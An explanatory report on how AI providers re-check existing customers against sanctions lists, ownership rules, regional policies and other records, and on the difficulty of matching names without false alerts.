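# Re-screening existing users of AI systems and withdrawing access when their status changes

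## What re-screening is, and why a check at sign-up is not enough

Re-screening means checking existing customers again, against records that may have changed since the last check. In AI, this is the job of providers, the companies that give customers access to an AI model or rent them computing power. Many providers already run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice from banking in which a company verifies who a customer is and whether that customer may have the service. A KYC check at sign-up shows only whether the customer qualified that day. Customers later change employers, sell their companies, are convicted of crimes or are added to sanctions lists, and a provider that never checks again keeps serving people it would now turn away.

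Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, was an ordinary customer of American technology companies until the US government sanctioned her in August 2025. The sanctions were for a vote years earlier that let the court's prosecutors investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by American troops. She lost her credit cards at once and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her, according to The Independent's *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa*. An e-book she bought shortly after she was sanctioned later vanished from her device. More than a year on, NPR's *What life under U.S. sanctions looks like for one ICC judge* (2026) found that some of her email, cloud and other technology services were still limited. Prost told NPR that the losses come "completely randomly", as one would expect if each company checks its customers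 on its own timetable. Some companies also go further than the law requires. Prost says the French insurer AXA refuses her claims without being legally obliged to.

Amazon could not have discovered any of this by inspecting Prost's passport or behaviour. Her name, nationality and job were the same in September 2025 as in July, and only a government record had changed. AI companies are in the same position. US sanctions law has no separate regime for AI, as The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains, and API access to a model, cloud computing and model customisation can all count as services that a US company may not supply to a sanctioned person.

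A status change is a new fact about a customer that bears on whether they may keep access. It usually has a specific date. For example, the US sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, on 20 August 2025 (Corlin, 2026, *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare*). When a customer no longer qualifies, the provider responds with a revocation, which ends their access or one level of it. The exposure window is the time between a customer becoming ineligible and losing access. If a provider checks only at sign-up, that window stays open indefinitely.

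A rule change can make an existing customer ineligible. In September 2025 the AI developer Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it would no longer serve organisations controlled by companies from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban covers any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies. A Singapore subsidiary of such a company that the old terms admitted became ineligible, even though its name, address and registration number would still have been correct. Governments can also change the rules for individuals. A US order of June 2026 briefly barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models.

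### Identity, records and conduct

People use "KYC" loosely for three activities that produce different kinds of knowledge and go wrong in different ways.

One is verifying identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how the company asks some users for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie, and asks organisations for a legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. The request can come when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during "routine platform integrity checks", so an account may be months old before its holder is asked. OpenAI also "occasionally" requests a government ID from users to confirm that they are eligible, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Even a repeated ID check is not re-screening, because it only confirms that the account holder is still the person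 they said they were, and Prost would have passed it every time.

Another is checking a known identity against records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international control of the computing power behind AI, treats this as a separate step from verification. The provider first establishes who the customer is, then compares that identity with global watchlists. Re-screening repeats this comparison over time. It depends on the earlier verification, because a provider that holds only an email address has nothing reliable to compare. It also depends on what the provider has promised to do with the identity data. Anthropic says in one place on its help page that it uses verification data only to confirm who a user is, and in another that it also uses the data to meet its legal and safety obligations. The company could hardly run the same names against a sanctions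 list every night under the first wording, though it probably could under the second.

The remaining activity is monitoring how people use the service. Most of this monitoring looks for misuse, but it can also reveal that a user is ineligible. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, relaying a Financial Times investigation, describes Anthropic checking signals such as the time zone of a user's computer, and pursuing "transfer stations", services that relay requests through overseas accounts. The investigation also found that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks. Each engineer could have held a genuine passport and appeared on no list. They were ineligible because of their location and employer, and a provider had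 little chance of learning either except from their traffic.

The cases of Prost and the ByteDance engineers show why a provider cannot substitute identity verification, records checks or monitoring for one another. A records check finds Prost, a judge whose conduct is blameless, but monitoring is needed to find the engineers, whose records are clean. In practice, one activity can lead to another. Anthropic, for example, reportedly demands identity documents from accounts that its monitoring has flagged. The activities also fail in different ways. Identity verification can fail because of a blurry photograph, which the user can retake. A records check can confuse two people who share a name, and the user may never learn why the account closed. Monitoring can flag an innocent pattern, such as the clock setting on a traveller's laptop, because it resembles rule-breaking.

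### From bank rules to vetted access

The idea came to AI from banks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) traces it to the US Bank Secrecy Act, later amended by the PATRIOT Act. These laws require financial institutions to identify their customers, verify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), examine riskier clients more closely, monitor clients continuously and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, extends similar standards to other countries. The duty to monitor clients continuously makes re-screening part of a bank's ordinary work.

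Banking offers a model for re-screening, but its history is also a warning. Egan and Heim note that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few institutions followed them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, people began splitting their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later tried to curb with criminal penalties. By 2022, financial-crime compliance cost institutions an estimated $40.7 billion a year in the United States. Continuing checks are a recurring expense, and the early history suggests that companies put off paying for them until they are forced to.

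Egan and Heim proposed that the US government impose a comparable scheme on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power on which developers train AI models. Their main argument was that a cloud company can shut off rented computing at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall a chip once it has gone abroad. They wanted providers to keep monitoring each customer's overall usage after sign-up for changes that would alter the original assessment, to keep records, and to report to the government any customer that fitted a high-risk profile. That profile would draw on the Treasury's list of sanctioned persons and the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations under export restrictions.

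The scheme was a partial plan for re-screening. It applied only above a threshold of computing power, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the level used to train GPT-4, so in 2023 it would have covered a handful of customers and nobody who just subscribed to a chatbot. They suggested requiring a comparison with the lists but gave no interval for repeating it. For the period after sign-up, they mostly described monitoring quantities, such as whether a customer suddenly bought far more computing power than its stated project needed.

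The proposal has since drawn two objections. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, judged KYC for cloud companies incompatible with other rules such as privacy law. Egan and Heim had anticipated part of this, since their scheme relies on chip-hours and never requires a provider to read a customer's code or data. But they also suggested that providers collect the birth dates, home addresses and ID numbers of a customer's key personnel and owners, so the scheme protects trade secrets better than personal information. The second objection is that customers can evade the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several providers or jurisdictions. Egan and Heim's remedy is for providers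 to share information, which may conflict with US antitrust law.

Vetting then spread from computing power to the models themselves. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlined how a developer might give its strongest hacking-related capabilities to cyber defenders only. The defender would apply, and the developer or a third party would check the organisation's legal status and security practices and run background checks on the staff who would have access. By 2026 OpenAI had Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic had Project Glasswing, both trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises companies for setting their own terms ad hoc, with no shared industry standard for who gets in. Deeper vetting also relies on more facts that can change. If a developer admits someone because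 of their job, their resignation is a status change that checking sanctions lists will not detect.

All of this assumes that the provider still controls the model. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call for identified users, logging and revocation for the most capable systems. They note that a developer can monitor, throttle or cut off users of a model it hosts, but not people running a downloaded copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Re-screening therefore can't end a user's access to a downloaded copy.

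### What each kind of provider knows

A model developer that sells directly to users is the provider best placed to combine all three activities on one account. It has the account details, sometimes has a verified identity, and can see how the customer uses the model.

When a cloud platform resells another company's model, the platform signs the contract and bills the customer, so the developer may have little direct knowledge of who the customer is. Some Chinese companies reached Claude this way, through foreign subsidiaries that used Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Free Press Journal. The developer's ban depended on how well the platform knew its own customers. Platforms can see some of how people use the models they serve, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests an automated system that keeps and inspects particular logs only when a precise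 filter signals misuse.

A company that rents out chips sees least of what its customers do. Customers run their own software on the hardware, and monitoring its content might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, the techniques that let a machine work on data its owner cannot read. What the company does have is quantities. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics, with a simple formula for each customer:

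Compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

If a customer runs 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, at half capacity for 30 days, the total is about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That total is the same whether the customer's parent company is in Toronto or Shenzhen, so a company that rents out chips has to find out about ownership from records.

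US export policy now pushes data centre operators to re-screen existing customers. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells operators to review their customer base for ownership or control from those countries, and to work out which current arrangements will need a licence within a 90-day transition period. The rule also presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not share information about its customers, so an operator cannot easily avoid finding out who its customers are.

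### From record to appeal

Re-screening runs from record to match, decision, cut-off and appeal, and it can fail at any step. It begins when a government, court or company registry records a new fact. The provider then has to match that record to an account, and may make a false match by mistaking a customer for somebody else.

Even after correctly matching a customer to a listed company, a provider may still have to decide whether to withdraw access. *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, July 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists the parent companies as having alleged links to the Chinese military, but the sales broke no US law. Anthropic's ownership rule would bar any of these subsidiaries that its Chinese parent majority-owns. The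 three American companies could therefore lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same customer from identical records. In other cases, the provider must withdraw access under a mandatory revocation rule, meaning a law or order that requires it.

Access can end all at once or in stages. Prost's cards stopped working immediately, but the court that employs her has had more warning. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that when the US government sanctioned the court itself on 9 October 2026, it gave American businesses 180 days to stop dealing with it and issued licences that keep some services, including email and web hosting, lawful until April 2027.

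Where a customer should appeal depends on which step went wrong. Anthropic has a form for asking its safeguards staff to review a ban, and they can reverse a false match or a bad decision, but they cannot take a name off a government list. Prost objects to the record itself, so in June 2026 she and two other judges of the court sued President Trump and members of his administration in a federal court in New York.

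## Which changes in a user's status count, and where they are recorded

Any provider can download the list that caused Judge Prost to lose her services, but few of the other facts that can end a customer's access are as easy to find. When a company sells a majority stake or a researcher resigns, a registry or employer holds the record and has no reason to tell an AI company. Six kinds of status change matter most to providers.

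| Status change | Who keeps the record | When the record changes | Can a provider see it? | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or export-control listing | Government departments, such as the US Treasury and Commerce Departments | Whenever the department adds or removes a name, on no fixed schedule | Yes, free of charge | Names, aliases, addresses; for people on the Treasury's list, usually a date of birth and often a passport number |
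| New owner or controller | Company registries and the companies themselves | When the company files, sometimes weeks after the sale | In some countries; the US has no public register of owners | Company number, owners' names, size of stake |
| Move to another country | No public register; the provider's own logs are the usual evidence | With each connection or payment | Yes, though a virtual private network can disguise it | Network address, billing address |
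| Loss of job or affiliation | Employer or university | When the person leaves | Only if the employer reports it or a work email stops working | Name, work email, role |
| Criminal conviction | Courts and police | At the verdict, and again after an appeal or pardon | Patchily; some countries open court files and others close them | Name, usually a date of birth, offence, case number |
| Ban by another provider | The provider that imposed it | At once | Not normally | Account email, payment card, device, sometimes an identity document |

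### Sanctions and export-control lists

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations whose property the US has frozen and with whom Americans may not deal. Prost is on this list. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Military End-User List and the Entity List, which names organisations that nobody may supply with certain US goods, software or technology without a licence. The government's Consolidated Screening List combines these and several other lists so that exporters can search them together.

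The effect of a listing depends on the list. OpenAI and Google could lawfully supply subsidiaries of companies on the Pentagon's list, but not a sanctioned firm. A provider therefore has to record which list each match came from. It also has to check for removals, or it will keep refusing people the Treasury has taken off its list.

These lists are the best records a provider has, but they contain only the companies that officials have named. A listed conglomerate may have hundreds of subsidiaries and can quickly register more.

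### Ownership tests

An ownership test closes this gap by treating a company as barred if a barred person or company owns or controls it. The Treasury has long applied a 50% rule, under which Americans must treat a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not on any list. The Commerce Department has modelled its own rule on this test. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company that reaches the threshold because two listed companies own 30% and 20% of it.

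Chains of companies are harder. Suppose that a listed company, Parent, owns 60% of Middle, and that Middle owns 60% of Customer, which has an account with an AI provider. One way to measure Parent's interest in Customer is to multiply the stakes:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

US rules apply the 50% test to each link in the ownership chain separately. Parent owns at least half of Middle, so Middle counts as restricted. Middle owns at least half of Customer, so Customer counts as restricted too. This holds even though Parent's indirect share of Customer is only 36%: if Customer pays out $100 in dividends, Middle receives $60, and Parent's share of that is $36. Commerce explains in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal, that its own rule counts stakes held by companies that are not on a restricted list themselves and are restricted only because of who owns them.

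Checking ownership one link at a time shows who controls the votes, whereas multiplying the stakes gives only a financial share. Parent can outvote Middle's other shareholders, so in practice it decides how Middle votes its 60% of Customer. If the chain had two more companies, each owning 60% of the next, the multiplied stake would fall to 13%, but Parent would still control the last company.

The link-by-link method is sometimes more lenient. Suppose instead that Parent owns 45% of Middle, Middle owns 60% of Customer, and Parent owns another 30% of Customer directly. Multiplication gives 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.57, which is over half. Under the link-by-link method, Middle is unrestricted because Parent holds less than half of it, so only Parent's direct 30% of Customer counts. Customer passes, although Parent is entitled to most of its profits and probably has considerable influence over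 how it is run.

To apply a test like this, a provider needs to know the size of every stake in the chain, and public registers rarely show it. Britain's register of people with significant control is one of the more open ones, but it records shareholdings in bands, one of which runs from just over 25% up to and including 50%. A stake of exactly 50%, which triggers the US test, is therefore recorded the same way as a stake of 30%. The provider would have to check the company's shareholder filings, then do the same for the company above it, which may be registered somewhere that doesn't publish shareholdings.

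### The Treasury and Commerce rules compared

Until 2025, the Commerce Department's restrictions applied only to companies named on its lists. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that the restrictions had not historically extended to the subsidiaries of listed companies, so a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List was a separate customer with no restriction of its own. Commerce changed this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it had designed the rule to be consistent with the Treasury's practice to limit the burden on business.

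Both rules apply at 50% ownership or more, and control alone does not trigger either. If a listed company appoints most of a customer's board but holds only 40% of its shares, neither rule applies to the customer.

The Treasury's rule extends a near-total ban on dealings, including services such as API access. Commerce's rule extends licence requirements for exports, so it matters most to companies that ship chips, software or model files. Commerce's rule applies only to foreign companies, and it leaves out a US company even if a listed party owns half of it, according to National Law Review. It covers companies owned by parties on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, but only by some of the people and organisations on the Treasury's list. If a company has several listed owners, the strictest licence terms that apply to any of them also apply to the company, even if that owner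 holds the smaller stake, according to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026).

Commerce also made sellers responsible for some of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a company that knows a customer may have a listed owner must work out the ownership percentages. If it cannot, it may need a licence before going ahead with the sale.

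The Affiliates Rule was in force for only about six weeks before Commerce suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to expire, Commerce published an extension through 10 January 2027. Unless the department acts again, the requirements will return unchanged after that date. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to the truce, under which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The law firm advises that the duty to look into ownership applies even during the suspension.

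If the rule returned in January, a foreign customer that a listed company half-owns would immediately become restricted, with no change to its ownership and no new entry on any list. Searching for the customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List would still return no match, so a provider would catch the change only if it had already recorded who owns its customers.

### Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy

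Anthropic applies an ownership test that does not depend on whether the parent company is on a list. Its Supported Regions Policy sets out where its AI model Claude is available, and its *Commercial Terms* bind business customers and their users to that policy. Anthropic defended the ownership ban it added in September 2025 by arguing that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to train rival models on its output, a practice called distillation.

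Anthropic was giving up revenue that US law allowed it to earn. An executive put the loss in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to International Business Times' *US AI Giant Anthropic Bars Chinese-owned Entities*. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in the same report, called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company.

Anthropic's threshold is "more than 50%", while the US rules use 50% or more. The difference matters for a joint venture in Singapore that a Chinese company and a local partner own equally. If the Chinese company were under US sanctions, the Treasury's rule would cover the venture. Anthropic's threshold would not, so Anthropic would have to rely on its broader wording, which covers organisations whose "ownership structures subject them to control" from an unsupported place. The same wording matters for the 60% and 60% chain.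 Anthropic counts indirect ownership but does not say whether to multiply stakes or follow them link by link. If it multiplied them, the customer at the bottom would be below the threshold at 36%, but still ineligible because a Chinese parent controls it.

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, describes restrictions on access based on where a company is registered or headquartered and on who controls it. A separate rule bans use from unsupported places. *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (72news.ru, 2026) quotes the rule that any country missing from Anthropic's list is unsupported. The list omits Russia, Belarus, China, Iran, Venezuela and Afghanistan, among others.

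Any one ground is enough to bar access. A French tourist cannot use Claude while in Minsk. A Moscow company cannot use it through staff who work in Paris. A Paris company cannot use it if a Moscow company owns most of its shares. The restrictions also cover access through cloud platforms and authorised resellers, where Anthropic may depend on the platform's or reseller's customer records.

Some Russian headlines presented this as a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* notes that Anthropic calls it a clarification of existing rules, and links it to the company's preparations to go public. "Clarification" is mostly fair, since the September 2025 announcement already covered control from unsupported places, but its only example was of companies owned by other companies. The November version, as Vedomosti describes it, also counts individuals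 from unsupported countries as controlling owners, so a provider applying it needs information about individual shareholders.

Citizenship alone is not a ground for losing access. Anthropic has described Claude.ai as available to customers "physically located" in a supported region, and none of the reported grounds refers to a user's passport. According to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*, a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company remains eligible. A French employee of a Moscow company, however, is ineligible when using Claude for that company. Some Russians living abroad have reported losing their accounts just after passport checks, but Life.ru's *Anthropic исключила Крым и новые регионы РФ из зоны доступа к нейросети* found that Anthropic had not declared citizenship a separate ground.

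Nationality may still matter for owners. 72news.ru writes that the policy excludes companies under the majority control of "citizens" of unsupported states, whereas Vedomosti refers more loosely to people from those states. Under the first wording, a Berlin design studio would be ineligible if its sole owner were a Russian citizen who left Moscow ten years ago. Under the second, its eligibility might depend on where the owner lives now. Anthropic says it is worried about what governments can compel a company to do, a concern that applies only weakly to the emigrant's studio.

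Nationality is much harder to use as a test, as the US order of June 2026 shows. Anthropic had no immediate way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew the two models the order covered from everyone, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. It could estimate a user's country from the connection, but its logs could not show citizenship.

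### Moving, and borders that move

A change of country is the status change that providers can observe most often. The network address shows roughly where a user is connecting from, while the billing address suggests where they live. Anthropic tells customers that the billing address must match the payment method's country of origin. Because Anthropic's rule concerns physical presence, a user on a two-week trip to Minsk is ineligible only during the trip. Closing the account would be strange when refusing requests until the user comes home would be enough.

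Providers also support different countries. Afghanistan is on OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* but not on Anthropic's list, so a user who moves to Kabul loses access to Anthropic's services but keeps access to OpenAI's. OpenAI warns that using its services from a country not on its list may lead to blocking or suspension.

Users can lose access without moving. Anthropic lists Ukraine as supported except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Russia occupies only parts of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine holds both regional capitals. izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* reports that people in the city of Zaporizhzhia lost access to Claude on mobile and wired connections, while residents of Kherson could not buy or activate a paid subscription. Companies registered in those regions also became ineligible,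 even if their staff work elsewhere in Ukraine. Zoom and the games company Electronic Arts had earlier used the same boundary. A regional boundary is easy to match against an address, but this one excluded people living under the Ukrainian government, which was presumably not the target.

### Employers, universities and other providers

If a provider gives a user access because of their job, only the employer has a good record of a resignation, and most employers have never agreed to share that record with the provider.

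*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply for access to biological AI tools through their employer, such as a university, company laboratory or other research institution. These tools, which include models that design proteins, could help somebody make a pathogen. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity and role and vouch for the intended use. It could also sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers. If a user misused the tool, the institution's standing with the provider would suffer, so it would have a reason to be careful.

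Feldman and colleagues' proposal handles admission well but does little about departure. The researcher makes a one-time request and then usually carries on without interruption. Review timelines are left to whoever runs the scheme, so the design itself doesn't require a university to report that a sponsored postdoc has left. The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the US and is one of the proposal's models, is stricter. Each institution designates a responsible official, who must notify the government immediately when the institution ends a person's access. An AI provider could ask for the same notice by contract. Without such a clause, the provider may first learn of a change when a researcher's work email starts to bounce.

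Employment can also make a person ineligible. Under Anthropic's policy, an engineer in Berlin who joins the local office of a Russian company can no longer use Claude for work, but becomes eligible again after leaving the company. Anthropic has no record of either event unless the employer buys the account.

A ban by another provider is even harder to see, because only the company that imposed it knows about it. Feldman and colleagues propose that platforms pool their bans in a shared exclusion list, so that a user removed for misuse could not just move to a competitor. The list would be more useful if it gave the reason for each ban. Without the reason, a provider could not tell a ban for trying to design a toxin, which should worry any provider, from a ban for logging in from Kabul, which should not worry OpenAI.

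### Bright lines, judgement and criminal records

Feldman and colleagues want the basic exclusions to rest on objective criteria, as they do in banking. They would refuse people and organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the State Department's list of Foreign Terrorist Organizations and Commerce's Entity List, along with individuals convicted under biological weapons statutes. For everyone else, institutions would decide whom to vouch for, and providers would judge which institutions to trust, based on evidence such as a biosafety committee, federally funded research under oversight or a good compliance history.

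Bright-line rules have advantages for re-screening. A computer can compare a customer with a list every night, two employees will reach the same answer, and the customer can learn exactly which entry caused the problem. Judgements of trust become outdated, take a lot of work to repeat, and pick up irrelevant facts. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor somebody is a useful signal of risk, but a small college may refuse because it has no staff to handle the paperwork, and the refusal would still count against an independent researcher.

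A criterion can be clear and still exclude the wrong people. The criteria in *Know Your Scientist* would deny Prost access to a protein-design model because she is on the Treasury's sanctions list, where she was placed for a judicial vote about Afghanistan. US companies have to refuse her anyway, but a provider outside the US that can choose its own criteria would have no safety reason to copy the whole list. A sensible test for any record is whether it helps predict what the person might do with the particular tool.

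Criminal convictions are the hardest case for that question. They have a great advantage over sanctions listings because, in a fair system, a court has heard evidence and a defence, and a higher court can correct mistakes. Some convictions are also plainly relevant. A provider would struggle to justify knowingly giving a pathogen-design tool to somebody convicted of making ricin as a weapon. US law already applies this reasoning to the pathogens themselves, and goes much further than Feldman and colleagues do. It bars anyone convicted of any crime punishable by more than a year in prison from handling select agents.

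The narrow version of the rule would catch almost nobody. Few people have been convicted under biological weapons statutes, and a person planning a first attack would have no such record. A conviction may also come years after the conduct, long after the provider could have seen warning signs in its own logs. There is no public register of these offenders comparable to the Treasury's list, so a provider would have to buy background checks or compile its own list from court files, then match users to those records by little more than name and date of birth.

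Widening the rule to all serious crimes would catch many more people, most of whom should not lose access. It would cover millions of Americans, many of them convicted of theft or drug offences that have no bearing on AI misuse. It would also reproduce any unfairness in policing and the courts. Foreign verdicts are a worse problem, because a provider that accepted every country's convictions would be enforcing, for example, those of people Russia has jailed for criticising its army. Many legal systems also treat old convictions as spent after a period of good behaviour, but a provider's copy of the record could keep someone out indefinitely.

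A criminal conviction is clearly not a good reason to withdraw an ordinary chatbot account. People leaving prison need the same tools as everybody else to write job applications and deal with officials, and excluding them would make nobody safer. The question is harder to settle for a trusted-access programme, where a conviction for a closely related offence, such as computer intrusion in a programme for cyber defenders, is a fair reason to refuse access or reduce it to the ordinary level. Even then, the provider need not hold the criminal record. Many laboratories and security firms already run background checks on their staff, and Feldman and colleagues propose that the institution confirm that a researcher is not on any exclusion list. An institution could also confirm whether someone has relevant convictions without sharing the details.

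## Matching accounts to records, and the problem of false matches

Sanctions lists identify people mainly by name, but thousands of people can share a name, and one person can spell theirs several ways. Before an AI provider can act on a new listing, it has to work out which of its accounts, if any, belong to the listed person. Banks do this for their customers and payments, and an AI provider could use most of their method.

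### From a name to a score

Screening software first normalises names by converting them to lower case and removing accents and punctuation. But software that applies English rules to Turkish names, for example, can turn one name into two, because Turkish has both a dotted and a dotless i.

The next difficulty is transliteration, the conversion of a name from one alphabet to another. A sanctions list may contain "Abd al-Rahman" while a Turkish bank records the same man as "Abdurrahman". Software can store the known variants, convert every name to one standard spelling, or compare names in the original script if both the list and the customer record include it. Sanctions lists often do include it. Of the 7,103 entries for individuals that Huyut (2026) took from the British and EU lists in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, 5,090 also gave the name in a non-Latin script.

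Spellings will still differ, so the software makes a fuzzy comparison, which measures how close two names are. A common method counts the letters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer name)

Turning "Mohamed" into "Muhammad" takes three single-letter edits, and the longer name has eight letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/8, or 0.63. "Ivanov" and "Ivanova" differ by one edit out of seven letters, which gives 0.86. But Mohamed and Muhammad are usually the same name, while Ivanov and Ivanova are the male and female forms of a surname and probably belong to different people, such as a brother and sister. Screening software therefore combines several measures. Some compare how names sound, and others ignore word order, so that "PROST, Kimberly" fully matches "Kimberly Prost".

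Comparing 10 million accounts with Huyut's 7,103 entries would take 71 billion comparisons. To avoid this, the software indexes name fragments, phone numbers and identity numbers, and examines only the pairs that share at least one of them. It then gives each remaining pair a score. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring system of OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other public records from 45 jurisdictions. The system weighs 18 features, including the similarity of the names, the dates and any shared identity numbers, and produces a score between 0 and 1. Somebody then has to choose the score above which a pair becomes an alert. OpenSanctions prefers a low threshold, which catches nearly every true match but gives its analysts more false ones to reject.

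A high match score can still be wrong. The OpenSanctions system gave a score of 0.98 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and different national identity numbers, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock. Only secondary identifiers, such as a date of birth, an identity number or a parent's name, can distinguish people with the same name.

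### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 200 belong to people on a sanctions list. Its name matching finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other accounts.

True matches = 200 × 0.95 = 190

False matches = 9,999,800 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Share of alerts that are right = 190 ÷ (190 + 10,000) ≈ 1.9%

Even a test that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would give this provider far more false matches than true ones, because it has about 50,000 innocent customers for every listed one. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off about 53 innocent customers for each listed person it removed.

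Suppose the provider adds identifiers such as date of birth and cuts the false-match rate to 0.001%. There are then about 100 false matches, and 190 of the 290 alerts, or 66%, are correct. A small team could review that many alerts. Someone should check each one before an account is closed, because about one in three is still wrong. The extra identifiers also don't help find the ten listed people whom the name match missed.

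### What tests have measured

Smith and colleagues point out that banks and their suppliers have mostly evaluated their screening in private. The best public figures therefore come from tests rather than from a working bank.

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, invented 12,200 customers and checked their names against the British and EU lists. Of these, 1,200 were listed people under various spellings, and the rest were innocent. The name match flagged about 15% of the innocent customers. That is 150 times the rate in the example above, because Huyut deliberately included a larger share of namesakes and near-namesakes than an ordinary customer base would have.

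A rule that cleared anyone whose date of birth conflicted with the listed one removed 82% of the false alerts, leaving 298 out of 1,653. The rule ignored small discrepancies, such as a swapped day and month or a year off by one. A stricter rule that required an exact match left the same 298 false alerts but also cleared 49% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, because Huyut had put a small error into half of their birth dates. Secondary identifiers therefore improve accuracy only if the provider allows for the errors in real records.

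The 95% in the hypothetical example is realistic as an average but not for every group. Huyut's name match found 93% of the listed people overall. It found everyone whose name was spelled exactly as on the list, 90.5% of those with Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling, and only 69% of those with Arabic-origin names in Turkish spelling. Adding a language model that compares names by learned similarity raised the last figure to 74%. Analysts never see the people the software misses at this stage, so careful review later cannot catch them.

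Smith and colleagues measured a later stage, after an index had discarded the easy cases. They used pairs of records that OpenSanctions staff had judged by hand or that followed from those judgements. When two records described different people or companies, OpenSanctions' older scoring system called them a match about 62% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 4% of the time, and it missed only slightly more of the true matches (0.9% against 0.6%). The language models had their own typical mistakes, chiefly with names in different scripts and trivial differences in dates. The false-match rate across a whole customer base would be lower than 62%, since most innocent customers would never reach this stage.

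### Reviewing an alert and remembering the answer

In a bank, a junior analyst usually looks at each alert first. Under the policy that Huyut wrote for the test, the analyst may clear a customer only if the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry, or if the name is a different name and not another spelling of the same one. A different nationality is not enough. All other alerts go to a more senior investigator.

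The work is repetitive, and language models can do much of it. In Huyut's test, Google's gemma-4-31b sent only 7 innocent customers to the senior stage, compared with 298 under the date rule. But the three models tested also cleared 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people. The date rule's only misses, 1.8% of the listed people, were 21 customers whose birth dates the test software had generated wrongly. When Huyut excluded them, the rule missed nobody, and the models no longer met the safety standard Huyut had set in advance.

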